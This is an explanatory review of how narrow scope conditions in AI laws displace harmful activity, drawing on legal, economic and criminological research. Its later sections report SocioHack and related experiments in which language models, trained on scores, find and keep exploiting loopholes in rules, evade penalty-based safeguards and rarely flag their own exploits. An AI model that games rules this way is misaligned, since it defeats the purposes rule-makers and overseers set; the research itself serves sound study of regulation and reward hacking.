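# How narrow scope conditions in AI rules shift harmful activity to forms the rules do not cover

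## What a scope condition is and how activity can fall outside it

A scope condition is the part of a rule that limits it to certain media, channels, products, actors, items or sizes. Suppose a state requires a label on every AI-made video that runs as a paid political advertisement. A campaign uses AI to make a misleading video of its opponent and posts it on its own account instead of buying advertising space, and supporters share it. The unpaid post falls outside the scope condition, "paid political advertisement", so voters see the video without a label and nobody has broken the law.

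Lawmakers now write many such conditions. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. They found that states had mostly legislated on deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) in two settings, politics and pornography.

Does a rule's narrow scope cause harmful activity to move into the forms the rule leaves out, or would the activity be there anyway? If activity does move, could the drafters have foreseen where?

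### Six kinds of scope condition

Legal scholars divide scope in several ways. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, separates what a regulation covers, whom it covers, where it applies and when. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, trace legal uncertainty about new technology to artifacts, actors and activities. A finer list is more useful for tracing movement, because each kind of condition leaves a different way out. Six kinds are common in AI rules:

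- Medium: Tennessee's ELVIS Act extended artists' publicity rights to AI-generated voices.
- Channel: the invented labelling rule applies to paid advertisements and not to ordinary posts.
- Product or declared purpose: the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, exempts systems built for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Actor: the same Act places most of its duties on the "provider", broadly the company that puts a system on the market under its own name.
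- Named item: in late 2025 the US government announced that Nvidia could sell one particular chip, the H200, to China.
- Numeric threshold: the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), a total known as training compute.

Many rules combine several kinds of scope condition. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. This wording combines a type of actor with a spending threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used two numerical thresholds: 10^26 FLOP of training compute and, after an amendment, at least $100 million in computing costs.

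The way a drafter joins conditions matters as much as the choice of conditions. If a rule applies only when conditions A, B and C all hold, changing any one of them takes the activity outside the rule. If any one of the three is enough for the rule to apply, a person must change all of them. Schuett recommends combining elements, and gives the example of a regulation for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). This combination spares harmless systems, but a police supplier could avoid the rule by changing only the training method.

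### Why drafters limit scope

Rule-makers seldom enact a goal itself, such as a simple ban on deception. Bennett Moses (2007) explains in *Recurring Dilemmas*, a study of law and technological change, that they want people to understand a rule from its text and courts to apply it without much expertise.

EU law requires that people be able to find out exactly what their obligations are, and the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Schuett draws on both principles to argue against using the term "artificial intelligence" to set a regulation's scope, because existing definitions are vague and include harmless things such as game-playing programs.

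Enforcement pushes in the same direction. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends that each element of a legal definition match something an authority can observe or document. Training compute became popular with regulators largely for this reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, notes that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, but test results are available only after development, and evidence of social impact only after release. Outsiders who run or monitor computing facilities may also be able to check the figure. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can use known "scaling laws" to predict roughly how capable a model would be from the resources that went into it. Compute serves as a proxy for harms that are much harder to measure.

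Free expression is also a serious constraint on rules about content. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws were too broad. Mandatory labels raise a related problem because they compel speech. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, US courts are more likely to uphold disclosure duties that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. A drafter who expects a lawsuit therefore has good reason to write "paid advertisement" instead of "any video".

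Cost is another reason to limit a rule's scope. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. A large company can absorb that more easily than a start-up can. Regulators have long addressed this problem by exempting small businesses. US workplace safety rules, for example, excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. Covering only the biggest developers also saves the regulator staff time, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count as an advantage.

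Finally, legislators compromise and sometimes hurry. Bennett Moses lists both among the ordinary reasons a rule fits its purpose badly from the start. A narrow condition may be needed to win a majority, and its supporters may know what it leaves out.

### Bright-line rules, standards and the fit between a rule and its goal

A bright-line rule fixes its test in advance, often as a number, while a standard leaves the judgement to whoever applies it. Bennett Moses uses a stock example from legal theory, the sign that reads "no vehicles in the park". The sign is a bright-line rule, or close to one, so drivers know before entering whether they are allowed in. If the aim is quiet, the park authority could instead prohibit noise that disturbs other visitors. This standard follows the aim more closely, but someone has to decide each time how much noise is too much.

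Either version can cover too little or too much, and one can judge this only against a stated goal. A single rule can also do both at once. Bennett Moses imagines a noisy "hover car" that escapes the vehicle ban by flying above the park, and a silent, harmless "bubble car" that the ban covers for no good reason.

AI rules can also be drafted too broadly. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI "decisions" affecting access to jobs, credit and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined "decision" so broadly that a firm might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the post.

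Numeric thresholds are the clearest kind of bright-line rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to cases above it. Their weakness, according to the report, is that they draw a line at one point when most risks rise gradually. A model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP is hardly safer than one trained with slightly more, yet the AI Act's presumption applies only to the larger model. A developer near the threshold therefore has a reason to stay below it. A standard has no exact line to stay under, but the uncertainty leads honest firms to spend money on legal advice and delays their work.

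### Avoidance and evasion

Avoidance means keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, whereas evasion means breaking the rule. The campaign that posts its video unpaid is avoiding the labelling law. It would be evading the law if it ran the video as a paid advertisement without the label, or if it secretly paid for a post that looks spontaneous and the law counts such a post as advertising.

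Evasion and avoidance call for different remedies. More inspectors can reduce evasion but not avoidance, because avoidance involves no violation for them to find. The boundary between the two is often unclear, and Yew and colleagues borrow the word "avoision" for conduct that sits on it. They apply the term only to behaviour that complies with a rule's text, runs against its intent and saves the firm money. One of their historical cases is a 2001 Chrysler car, which the company designed to count as a light truck so that it would face less burdensome environmental requirements than a passenger car.

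The AI Act gives firms a strong reason to avoid its rules lawfully, since compliance is expensive and fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Still, Yew and colleagues' taxonomy consists mostly of predictions based on precedents from other fields. They acknowledge that there was little documented avoision of the Act when they wrote.

### Displacement, original gaps and drift

Harmful activity outside a rule has three possible explanations, which look the same to an outside observer. Such activity is easy to find, but finding it does not show that the rule pushed it there.

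Displacement occurs when a rule causes activity to move from a form it covers to one that is uncovered or less policed. An example would be a campaign that planned to buy advertisements but switched to unpaid posts after learning of the labelling law. The new form need not be lawful. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that rules that bind only established firms may shift activity to less scrupulous providers if new firms can enter the market easily.

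An original gap is harmful activity that was outside the rule from the start. For example, the campaign may always have relied on unpaid posts. Crootof and Ard describe such a gap in US gun law, which requires a license to make firearms for sale but not for personal use. The omission mattered little until 3D printers arrived, because few people had the skill or equipment to make their own guns.

Drift is activity that leaves a rule's scope because technology or markets changed for reasons unrelated to the rule. For example, campaigns might stop buying advertisements because free short videos had begun to reach more voters. Bennett Moses gives the real case of a 1992 US statute meant to compensate copyright owners for digital home recording. Congress wrote it with digital tapes in mind, and it lost most of its use when copying moved to the internet.

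Telling the three apart requires a measurement from before the rule and a comparison with a similar place without such a rule. The invented figures below are monthly counts of unlabelled AI-made campaign videos in a state with the labelling law and in a neighbouring state without one.

| | Paid, state with the law | Unpaid, state with the law | Paid, neighbour | Unpaid, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
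| Before the law | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| After: original gap only | 30 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| After: displacement | 30 | 90 | 100 | 40 |
| After: drift | 30 | 90 | 30 | 90 |

With an original gap, the unpaid videos existed before the law and their number does not change. With displacement, unpaid videos increase only in the state where the law applies, starting around the time campaigns learn of it. With drift, they increase in both states, after the new technology arrives or the market changes.

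Real data will usually show both drift and displacement. If unpaid videos rose from 40 to 90 in the state with the law and from 40 to 60 next door, the neighbour's increase of 20 would be the estimate for drift, and the other 30 in the first state would be the estimate for displacement. Dividing that 30 by the fall in paid videos that the law caused gives the displacement ratio. The estimate is reliable only if the neighbour resembles the first state and campaigns are not moving their operations across the border. The "before" count should also end before the bill becomes public, because some campaigns will switch early.

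Few of the familiar stories about loopholes come with evidence of displacement. Yew and colleagues report that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals, which gave them crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover. But plant breeders had already been using radiation to cause mutations for decades, so at least part of this activity fell into an original gap in the rules and was not displaced by them. Showing displacement would require evidence that mutation breeding grew after the rules arrived, and grew faster in Europe than elsewhere.

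Drift and displacement are also hard to tell apart when a rule uses a compute threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They attribute its strength to a new method that trains a model to reason at length before it answers, so that much of the computing happens after training. This is drift, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise cites the compute used in the first stage of training as a proxy that went wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that companies may have an incentive to keep models just below a legal threshold, which would be displacement. A capable model below the threshold could result from either. A cluster of models just below it would be much better evidence of displacement if the cluster appeared only after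 legislators had announced the threshold and there was no technical reason for models of that size.

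## Theory: why activity moves and when it stays put

Economists and legal scholars studied how businesses get around rules long before anyone regulated AI. Most of their theory comes from banking and tax, where firms respond quickly and large sums are at stake. It predicts that activity will move whenever moving is profitable. Criminologists have studied a similar question about crime, with more encouraging findings.

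### Goodhart's boundary problem

Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argued that any effective rule puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business flows outwards. An appendix with the same title in *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a set of reform proposals from the financial crisis that began in 2007, follows the process step by step:

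1. An effective rule stops firms from doing what they would otherwise choose to do, which usually lowers their profits.
2. Similar products outside the rule now earn more, so customers and investors move some of their business there.
3. Firms inside the rule want a share of that business and open connected operations outside it. Before the crisis, banks did so by setting up separate investment companies and hedge funds.
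4. Regulators extend the rule to close the gap, and firms look for the next one. The rules grow more complex without becoming any harder to get around.

British "fringe banks" went through most of this cycle in the 1970s. They provided much of the country's property finance without being subject to the controls on ordinary banks, and they failed when the property market collapsed in autumn 1973. The Bank of England organized a rescue of the better ones, and the 1979 Banking Act extended the boundary to cover all banks. According to the appendix, regulation only partly explains why this lending grew outside the main banks, so even this standard example of the boundary problem mixes displacement with other causes.

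Regulation can raise a firm's profits by giving customers more confidence in its product or by keeping competitors out. The firm then has a reason to keep its activity within the scope of the rules. An AI developer whose customers want proof of safety might be in this position.

Where a rule does impose a cost, the incentive to move may last as long as the rule does. In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, and their trades bring the two prices together. Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that in regulatory arbitrage, two economically identical transactions keep different prices because one of them still carries a regulatory cost. If he is right, a gap in an AI rule will not become less attractive just because many people use it.

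### What holds activity in place

Gaps between laws are common worldwide, and Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, asks why people do not exploit them more. Pollman starts from the work of the tax scholar Victor Fleischer, whose *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) defines the practice as restructuring a deal to reduce regulatory costs without changing its underlying economics very much. In one of his examples, a company incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, even though its owners could control it more easily if it incorporated in Delaware. The choice makes sense only if the tax saving is larger than the extra costs of being in Bermuda.

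Fleischer lists five constraints on arbitrage: anti-avoidance law, transaction costs, professional reputation, ethics and politics. Transaction costs include the effort of finding a partner, bargaining, monitoring the result and dealing with someone who has better information. Professional reputation here means mainly the standing of the lawyers who design a scheme. Fleischer suspects that reputation and ethics are "almost trivial" restraints in practice, because arbitrage is so widespread.

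Pollman gives more weight to a company's public reputation, which she calls its social license. Her main case is Uber, which kept its prices low partly by treating drivers as contractors instead of employees. In 2017, after a series of scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's license, citing public safety failings and a software tool the company had used to hide from law enforcement elsewhere. Uber won the license back on appeal in 2018, for a shorter period than usual and with new conditions. The authority's reasons make the case better evidence that a company can suffer for evading the law than that it will suffer for lawfully avoiding it.

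Public pressure also depends on people seeing what a company does, as Pollman points out. It should therefore restrain a well-known AI company much more than an anonymous person running an image generator at home.

She adds that laws come in bundles, so a company that moves abroad to escape one law also changes its tax position, its access to skilled workers and its relations with investors. This discourages moves between countries more than changes of form. A campaign that replaces a paid advertisement with an ordinary post, for example, stays under the same government and keeps the same staff.

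### How governments and companies respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or "evade", which seems to include lawful avoidance. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its law, for example to cover conduct abroad that has effects at home. Finally, companies may leave the market. The game can end with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

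For a narrow rule, the game centers on three moves: the government enacts the rule, companies avoid it, and the government extends it. Whether companies avoid the rule depends partly on whether they expect the government to extend it. Switching costs money, and a company that expects the government to close the gap within a year has only a year to earn that money back. Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect more compliance when companies fear that regulation will escalate, and more evasion when a government lacks the technical skill or political will to close loopholes.

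Extending a rule also has drawbacks. *AI regulation* (2025), the academic article behind the game, describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If every country insists on its own rules and enforces them strictly, companies find fewer gaps, but they have to build separate products for each country or abandon some markets. The game organizes the possibilities but does not estimate how often each ending occurs.

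A narrow rule can also change the behavior of companies that never leave its scope. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both of them. In the model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. Counting products inside and outside the rule would not reveal this effect.

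### Three ways to reduce exposure to the AI Act

Yew and colleagues sort the ways companies might avoid the EU's AI Act into three tiers, according to how much of the Act a company escapes.

A company that acted to stay outside the Act's scope would escape the Act altogether. It might, for example, add a human step so it can argue that its product is not an AI system as the Act defines one. Seed producers did something similar when they turned to radiation and chemicals.

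A company can also try to qualify for one of the exemptions, such as those for scientific research and open-source software. Yew and colleagues cite Japan, which used a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. A company that keeps its findings secret could likewise claim the AI Act's research exemption, even though the exemption exists partly to spread innovation.

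A company that avoids the Act's stricter categories is still covered by the Act but has lighter duties. AI systems for education count as high-risk, so a company might present its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. Chrysler did something similar with a car that counted as a light truck, which Yew and colleagues attribute to the distance between its wheels. Because light trucks faced an import tax, the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats and seatbelts to turn them back into trucks.

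Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that little avoidance had been documented. Timing may partly explain this. The news site Observer reported in 2026 that EU institutions had delayed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies have had little reason to restructure their products to avoid duties that do not yet apply.

### A simple model of switching

A short inequality captures much of this theory. An actor moves to an uncovered form when

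C > S + V

where C is the cost of complying with the rule, S is the cost of switching and V is the value the actor loses because the new form is less useful. All three are in the same unit, such as dollars.

Suppose a campaign has to label its AI-made advertisement, and the label makes the advertisement less persuasive, which costs the campaign the equivalent of $5,000 (all figures here are invented). Switching to unpaid posts would cost $1,000 in staff time, and reaching fewer voters would cost the equivalent of another $3,000. The campaign switches because the total of $4,000 is less than $5,000. If the smaller audience cost it $6,000 instead, switching would cost $7,000, so it would keep the advertisement and add the label.

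Real cases differ widely in S and V. Before the EU's new privacy law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms and conditions so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Pollman describes this as a change on paper that users would hardly have noticed when using the service. The file-sharing network Gnutella gave up much more for its legal position. Its designers removed almost all central control to avoid the copyright liability that had destroyed Napster, an earlier service, but the network was unstable and performed poorly. Later services such as Kazaa brought back some hierarchy to make sharing work better.

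Besides complying with a rule or switching to a form of the activity it does not cover, an AI company can break the rule and risk a fine, or lobby to change it. It will switch only if that is cheaper than all three alternatives. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes a similar principle from patent law: a competitor will design around a patent only if that is cheaper than buying a license or paying the penalty for infringement.

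Sometimes the only way to comply with a rule is to stop. A person who makes sexual deepfakes of classmates cannot comply with a ban by adding a label, so C is everything that person gets from the activity. C is small for someone mildly curious, who may stop after a little inconvenience, and large for someone determined or making money from it. A narrow ban may therefore stop many casual users while the most committed ones move to something it does not cover.

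The model assumes that people know the rule and compare costs sensibly. Many do not, especially individuals who have never read the law, so the model is more reliable for large companies with legal departments.

### The displacement ratio and net harm

The displacement ratio summarizes the result of all these decisions. It is the rise in uncovered activity divided by the fall in covered activity. If a rule reduces covered harmful items by 800 and causes 500 more to appear in uncovered forms, the ratio is 500 ÷ 800, or 0.625. People stopped making the other 300 items or brought them into compliance.

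A ratio below 1 does not guarantee that the rule reduced harm, because a moved item may do more or less harm than the item it replaced. Let each covered item do one unit of harm and let k be the harm from each moved item. Then

change in total harm = (500 × k) − 800

If k is 1, total harm falls by 300 units. If k is 1.8, the moved items do 900 units of harm and the total rises by 100. The total stays the same when k is 1.6, which is 1 divided by the displacement ratio. In general, a rule reduces total harm only if the displacement ratio multiplied by k is less than 1.

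Activity can become more harmful when it moves outside a rule's boundary. The appendix on the boundary problem warns that regulators have less information about firms outside the boundary, and that those firms may manage their risks less well. It also gives a case in which movement helped. Foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge office project in London, and British bank regulators were relieved because their goal was to protect British banks, which had not taken on the risk. The value of k therefore depends on what a rule is meant to prevent and whose harm counts.

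The ratio also depends on what is counted. If a campaign replaces one advertisement with ten unpaid posts, the number of uncovered items rises by ten, even though the campaign may reach fewer people than before. Views or victims will often be a better unit than items. The calculation of harm also leaves out compliance costs and any burden on harmless activity.

### What criminologists have found

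Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves to another place, time, target, method or type of offense in response to a prevention measure. The opposite effect is a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also drops in places or against targets that the measure does not protect. For example, an offender who does not know exactly where the police are patrolling may avoid the whole neighborhood.

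In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making particular crimes harder or riskier to commit, for instance with better locks or lighting. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks that the evaluations allowed and signs of diffusion in 27%. Where displacement did occur, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime that the measure had achieved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives their results by type:

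| Where crime might move | Number of checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another type of offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All types | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The overall balance depends heavily on the checks for movement to another place. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in only 17%. These figures are more relevant to AI rules limited to a medium, channel or product, since such rules give people a reason to change their method or target rather than their location.

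These percentages measure how often reviewers saw signs of movement, not how much crime moved, so they are not displacement ratios. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and it recommends using the numbers only as a general guide.

Later reviews of policing are mostly encouraging, but they have less evidence on displacement than on crime. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (2019) covers programs that concentrate on the people or groups most involved in serious crime. No study found significant displacement into surrounding areas, and some found signs of diffusion, although none was a randomized trial. *Police stops to reduce crime* (2023) reports a 13% reduction in crime in treated areas compared with control areas, but it has crime data from nine studies and displacement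 data from only four. *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (2020) has data on displacement or diffusion from eight studies.

Studies can also miss displacement by checking only nearby areas. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (2019) combines 40 tests, most of which checked only whether crime had moved to the streets next to the policed area. The review repeats an old warning from the criminologists Barr and Pease that if displacement were complete, some of the crime would scatter so widely, or change form so much, that no study could find it. Finding no displacement to adjacent streets therefore doesn't rule out that crime moved farther away or changed form.

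Applying these findings to AI also requires care because S is often much lower online. A burglar who changes neighborhoods has to travel and learn an unfamiliar area, while a person whose image tool starts refusing requests may be able to open another website in seconds. When S is that low, the model predicts more displacement than criminologists usually find.

Something like diffusion also happens in technology markets. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple adopted them worldwide, because one version of a product can be cheaper than several. Lancieri and colleagues give this example but doubt that the AI Act will have the same influence. They note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe.

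### Predictions that data could test

Taken together, these theories imply several predictions about narrow AI rules:

- The displacement ratio should be higher where the uncovered form is cheap to adopt and almost as useful. A campaign can replace an advertisement with a post in minutes, whereas redesigning a chip takes engineers and money, so a rule limited by channel should leak faster than one limited by hardware.
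- A rule that costs little to obey, or that nobody enforces, should displace very little. The appendix on the boundary problem even treats a lack of avoidance as a possible sign that a rule is ineffective. Researchers who find no movement should check whether the covered activity fell at all.
- Cases should cluster just below a numeric threshold once legislators announce it, as the same appendix describes for size limits in finance.
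- Reputation should restrain well-known companies more than anonymous actors. After a rule takes effect, a larger share of the remaining harm should therefore come from people and services that the public has never heard of.
- When legislators extend a rule to the form that activity moved into, some of it should move again. The second movement should be smaller if the next available substitute is clearly worse.
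- Where one version of a product is cheaper than two, companies should apply the required safeguards to uncovered products as well. Harmful activity would then fall on both sides of the boundary, and the displacement ratio would be negative.

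## Simulation experiments: AI models searching rules for gaps

Theory predicts that when legislators extend a rule to cover the form an activity has shifted to, some of the activity will shift again. Testing this on real laws is slow because a legislature may take years to close a single gap. In a simulation, researchers can close a gap, observe the result and repeat this many times.

SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems that researchers published in June 2026, tests whether a language model trained to score well inside a rule system will find gaps in the rules without being told to look for them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Models often find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. The SocioHack researchers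 noticed that regulations resemble these scoring systems, since they set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but spell out only part of their purpose.

### How SocioHack works

The researchers rebuilt 32 of the systems from real regulations, including rules on insider trading, drug patents, airline tickets and the salary cap in US professional basketball. They left out the amendments that later closed known gaps, and marked the model's answers against those amendments. Another 20 systems contain gaps that the researchers planted. The remaining 20 are copies of the systems with planted gaps, moved to invented settings such as a magical academy so that a model cannot rely on what it has read about real institutions.

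Each run repeats four steps:

1. The model reads the rules, its role and a list of outcomes that earn or lose points. It then writes six strategies in plain language.
2. A second AI model, the simulator, works out which actions each strategy involves and what would follow from them, and calculates a score.
3. When a strategy succeeds by exploiting a gap, an AI model writes a new rule, or patch, to close it.
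4. Training makes high-scoring strategies more likely, and the next round starts with the patch in force.

Ten rounds produce 60 strategies for each system. The main experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to run the simulations and write the patches.

### What the model found

After training, the model's strategies matched 61.25% of the withheld amendments in the 32 historical systems. A match means the strategy used the gap that the amendment closed. Precision, the share of the model's strategies that matched a real amendment, was 90.85%.

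The researchers compared training with three search methods that leave the model unchanged: sampling 60 separate attempts, prompting the model repeatedly while showing it the growing list of patches, and running an evolutionary search that combined and altered the best strategies so far. The table gives the share of known gaps that each method found.

| Method | Historical systems | Planted gaps, realistic settings | Planted gaps, invented settings |
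|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 separate attempts | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Training added only 7.5 percentage points to what the untrained model achieved in 60 attempts at the historical systems. In the invented settings, training did worse than separate attempts. The researchers say this is because each invented setting has one concentrated, planted gap that any method can find quickly, while real regulations have several gaps that interact.

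The historical result may also reflect memory, because the gaps in those systems are public knowledge and the model may have read about them. Memory cannot explain all the findings, however, because every method also found more than half of the gaps in the invented settings.

After the same training, four other downloadable models from the Qwen and Gemma families matched 46% to 52% of the historical amendments. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models, which are much more capable.

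Common safeguards did little to stop the search. Models often refused when the researchers told them outright to hack a system, but almost never when told to earn a high score. When the researchers asked the trained model to review its own strategies, it flagged as exploitative only 37% of the gaps it had found. When they multiplied the penalties in the scoring by as much as 20, the model took longer to find its first gap but still found most of the gaps.

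### Why patching did not settle down

The researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems to see whether the model would run out of gaps, but it kept finding them.

| Rule system | Different gaps found | Patches in force at the end | Round with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
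| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

Many patches banned the visible features of a strategy but not its underlying mechanism. For example, if legislators learned that campaigns were asking supporters to share unlabelled videos, they might extend the labelling law for political advertisements to "videos shared at a campaign's request". A campaign could then post a video where supporters would find it, without asking them to share it, and still benefit from unlabelled distribution. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, the model likewise adapted its later strategies to the wording of the patches but kept the same basic exploit.

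Patching still reduced what the model could gain. Scores peaked early in most of the systems and then declined, even as the count of gaps rose. This fits the prediction that later shifts become less attractive as the remaining substitutes get worse. Counting gaps would therefore overstate how badly the patches failed.

An AI model also wrote the patches, and the simulation had no court that could apply a rule according to its purpose. A human drafter who understood the mechanism might have closed some gaps permanently.

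The drug-patent system can be compared with history because it simulates the Hatch–Waxman Act, the US law that governs how cheaper generic drugs reach the market. Under the act, a patent lawsuit by the original manufacturer can delay approval of a generic for 30 months, and manufacturers once obtained several delays in a row. The first patch in the simulation stopped repeated delays, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited settlements that pay a competitor to stay out of the market. The Supreme Court allowed antitrust challenges to such settlements in 2013. Later patches restricted the number of lawsuits per drug and "product hopping", in which a manufacturer moves patients to a slightly changed version of a drug. Bills before Congress contain similar restrictions but had not passed as of 2026.

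The match is striking, but it comes from one case with three stages, which a random ordering would get right one time in six. Both the model and the patch writer may also have been exposed to accounts of the reforms and the bills. The researchers call the ordering a tendency, not a guarantee.

### How well the simulation stands in for institutions

Every SocioHack result depends on AI models reading strategies correctly. To check the AI judge that matched strategies to amendments, the researchers had two people label 100 strategy-amendment pairs without seeing its answers. The two agreed on only 83, so the task is partly a matter of opinion. A third person settled the rest, and the judge agreed with the final human label on 93 of the 100 pairs. In three of its seven errors, the judge counted a strategy as a match when it only did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent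 boxes.

The simulator did less well. Pairs of readers checked whether it had correctly identified the actions in 64 strategies, and both judged it correct for 81% of them. The figure was 74% for strategies in which the simulator had recorded at least one action. These errors affect the scores used in training.

A model could also score well by learning the simulator's quirks instead of finding real gaps. To test for this, the researchers showed the model pairs of its own plans and asked which would score higher. It chose correctly 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This is some evidence that the model had not learned the quirks, although training can push a model towards plans that a simulator scores highly without making it able to predict the scores.

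Using language models in place of people calls for caution because the results can depend heavily on the model. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the profiles of 10,000 imaginary residents and asked what each would do in situations that might lead to crime. For one developed country, Qwen2.5 produced an assault rate of 0.25%, close to the recorded 0.26%, but Llama 3.3 produced 12%. Wang and colleagues also simulated a labour dispute with a legislature that revised the law as cases arose, and observed a "cat-and-mouse" pattern similar to the one in SocioHack.

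None of these experiments measures real harm. SocioHack uses its own rules to set what each action costs and earns, whereas a real company would also face transaction costs and risks to its reputation. The benchmark also doesn't count how much activity stays within the rules, so it can't be used to calculate a displacement ratio. It shows that a model can find a way around a rule, but how many people would use it is unknown.

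### Simulated firms near a legal threshold

Theory also predicts that cases will cluster just below a numeric threshold. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) tests this with 80 simulated firms. The firms are simple learning programs, not language models, and choose among seven strategies that range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. A regulator audits the firms, which copy profitable competitors.

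He measures clustering as

B = (number of firms with 0 ≤ θ − r ≤ ε) ÷ (total number of firms)

where r is the riskiness of a firm's conduct, θ is the legal limit and ε is a small margin. With the starting limit of 0.58 and a margin of 0.045, a firm counts if its risk lies between 0.535 and 0.58.

The share of firms in this band rose from 36.7% under a vague rule to 41.1% under a precise, machine-readable one, and harm to consumers increased by about 15%. The share that the regulator could observe rose much more, from 28.1% to 40.3%, because the precise rule also made firms' positions easier to measure. Similarly, better reporting can make a cluster of AI models below a compute threshold appear to grow faster than it really does.

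He then let the regulator adjust the limit and the audit rate whenever harm or clustering rose. This changed the share of firms near the line by only 0.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Another design varied audits at random and added a check on harmful outcomes, without increasing the expected number of audits. It reduced clustering by 3.2 percentage points and harm by about an eighth, and most of the reduction in harm came from the outcome check.

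Even under this design, the share of firms using a separate loophole strategy rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.6%. A regulator that watched only the threshold would have missed this increase. The size of these effects depends on invented costs, and He assumed that operating near the limit is cheaper for firms, so the simulation is mainly useful for comparing regulators' responses.

### Models asked directly to find gaps in statutes

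SocioHack presents rules in a short, structured form. Real statutes run to hundreds of pages, and models from 2024 and 2025 performed much worse on them.

In *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers made small changes to real legislation that broke something important. One changed a few definitions, which still looked ordinary but narrowed the law's scope so that it no longer covered conduct a reader would expect to be illegal. Six AI models received the original and altered texts and had to identify the serious flaw. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 10% of attempts, and the others succeeded in 1.85% to 6.67%. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models.

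That test accepts only one answer per puzzle, so a model that found a different, genuine gap would get no credit. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used a test in which any scheme that worked could earn full marks, even if it differed from the expected one. They assembled 36 known US schemes for reducing tax, 21 of which relied on a clever reading of legal texts instead of delaying tax or shifting income to someone else. They gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, but none of the steps, and a tax expert graded each scheme the models proposed.

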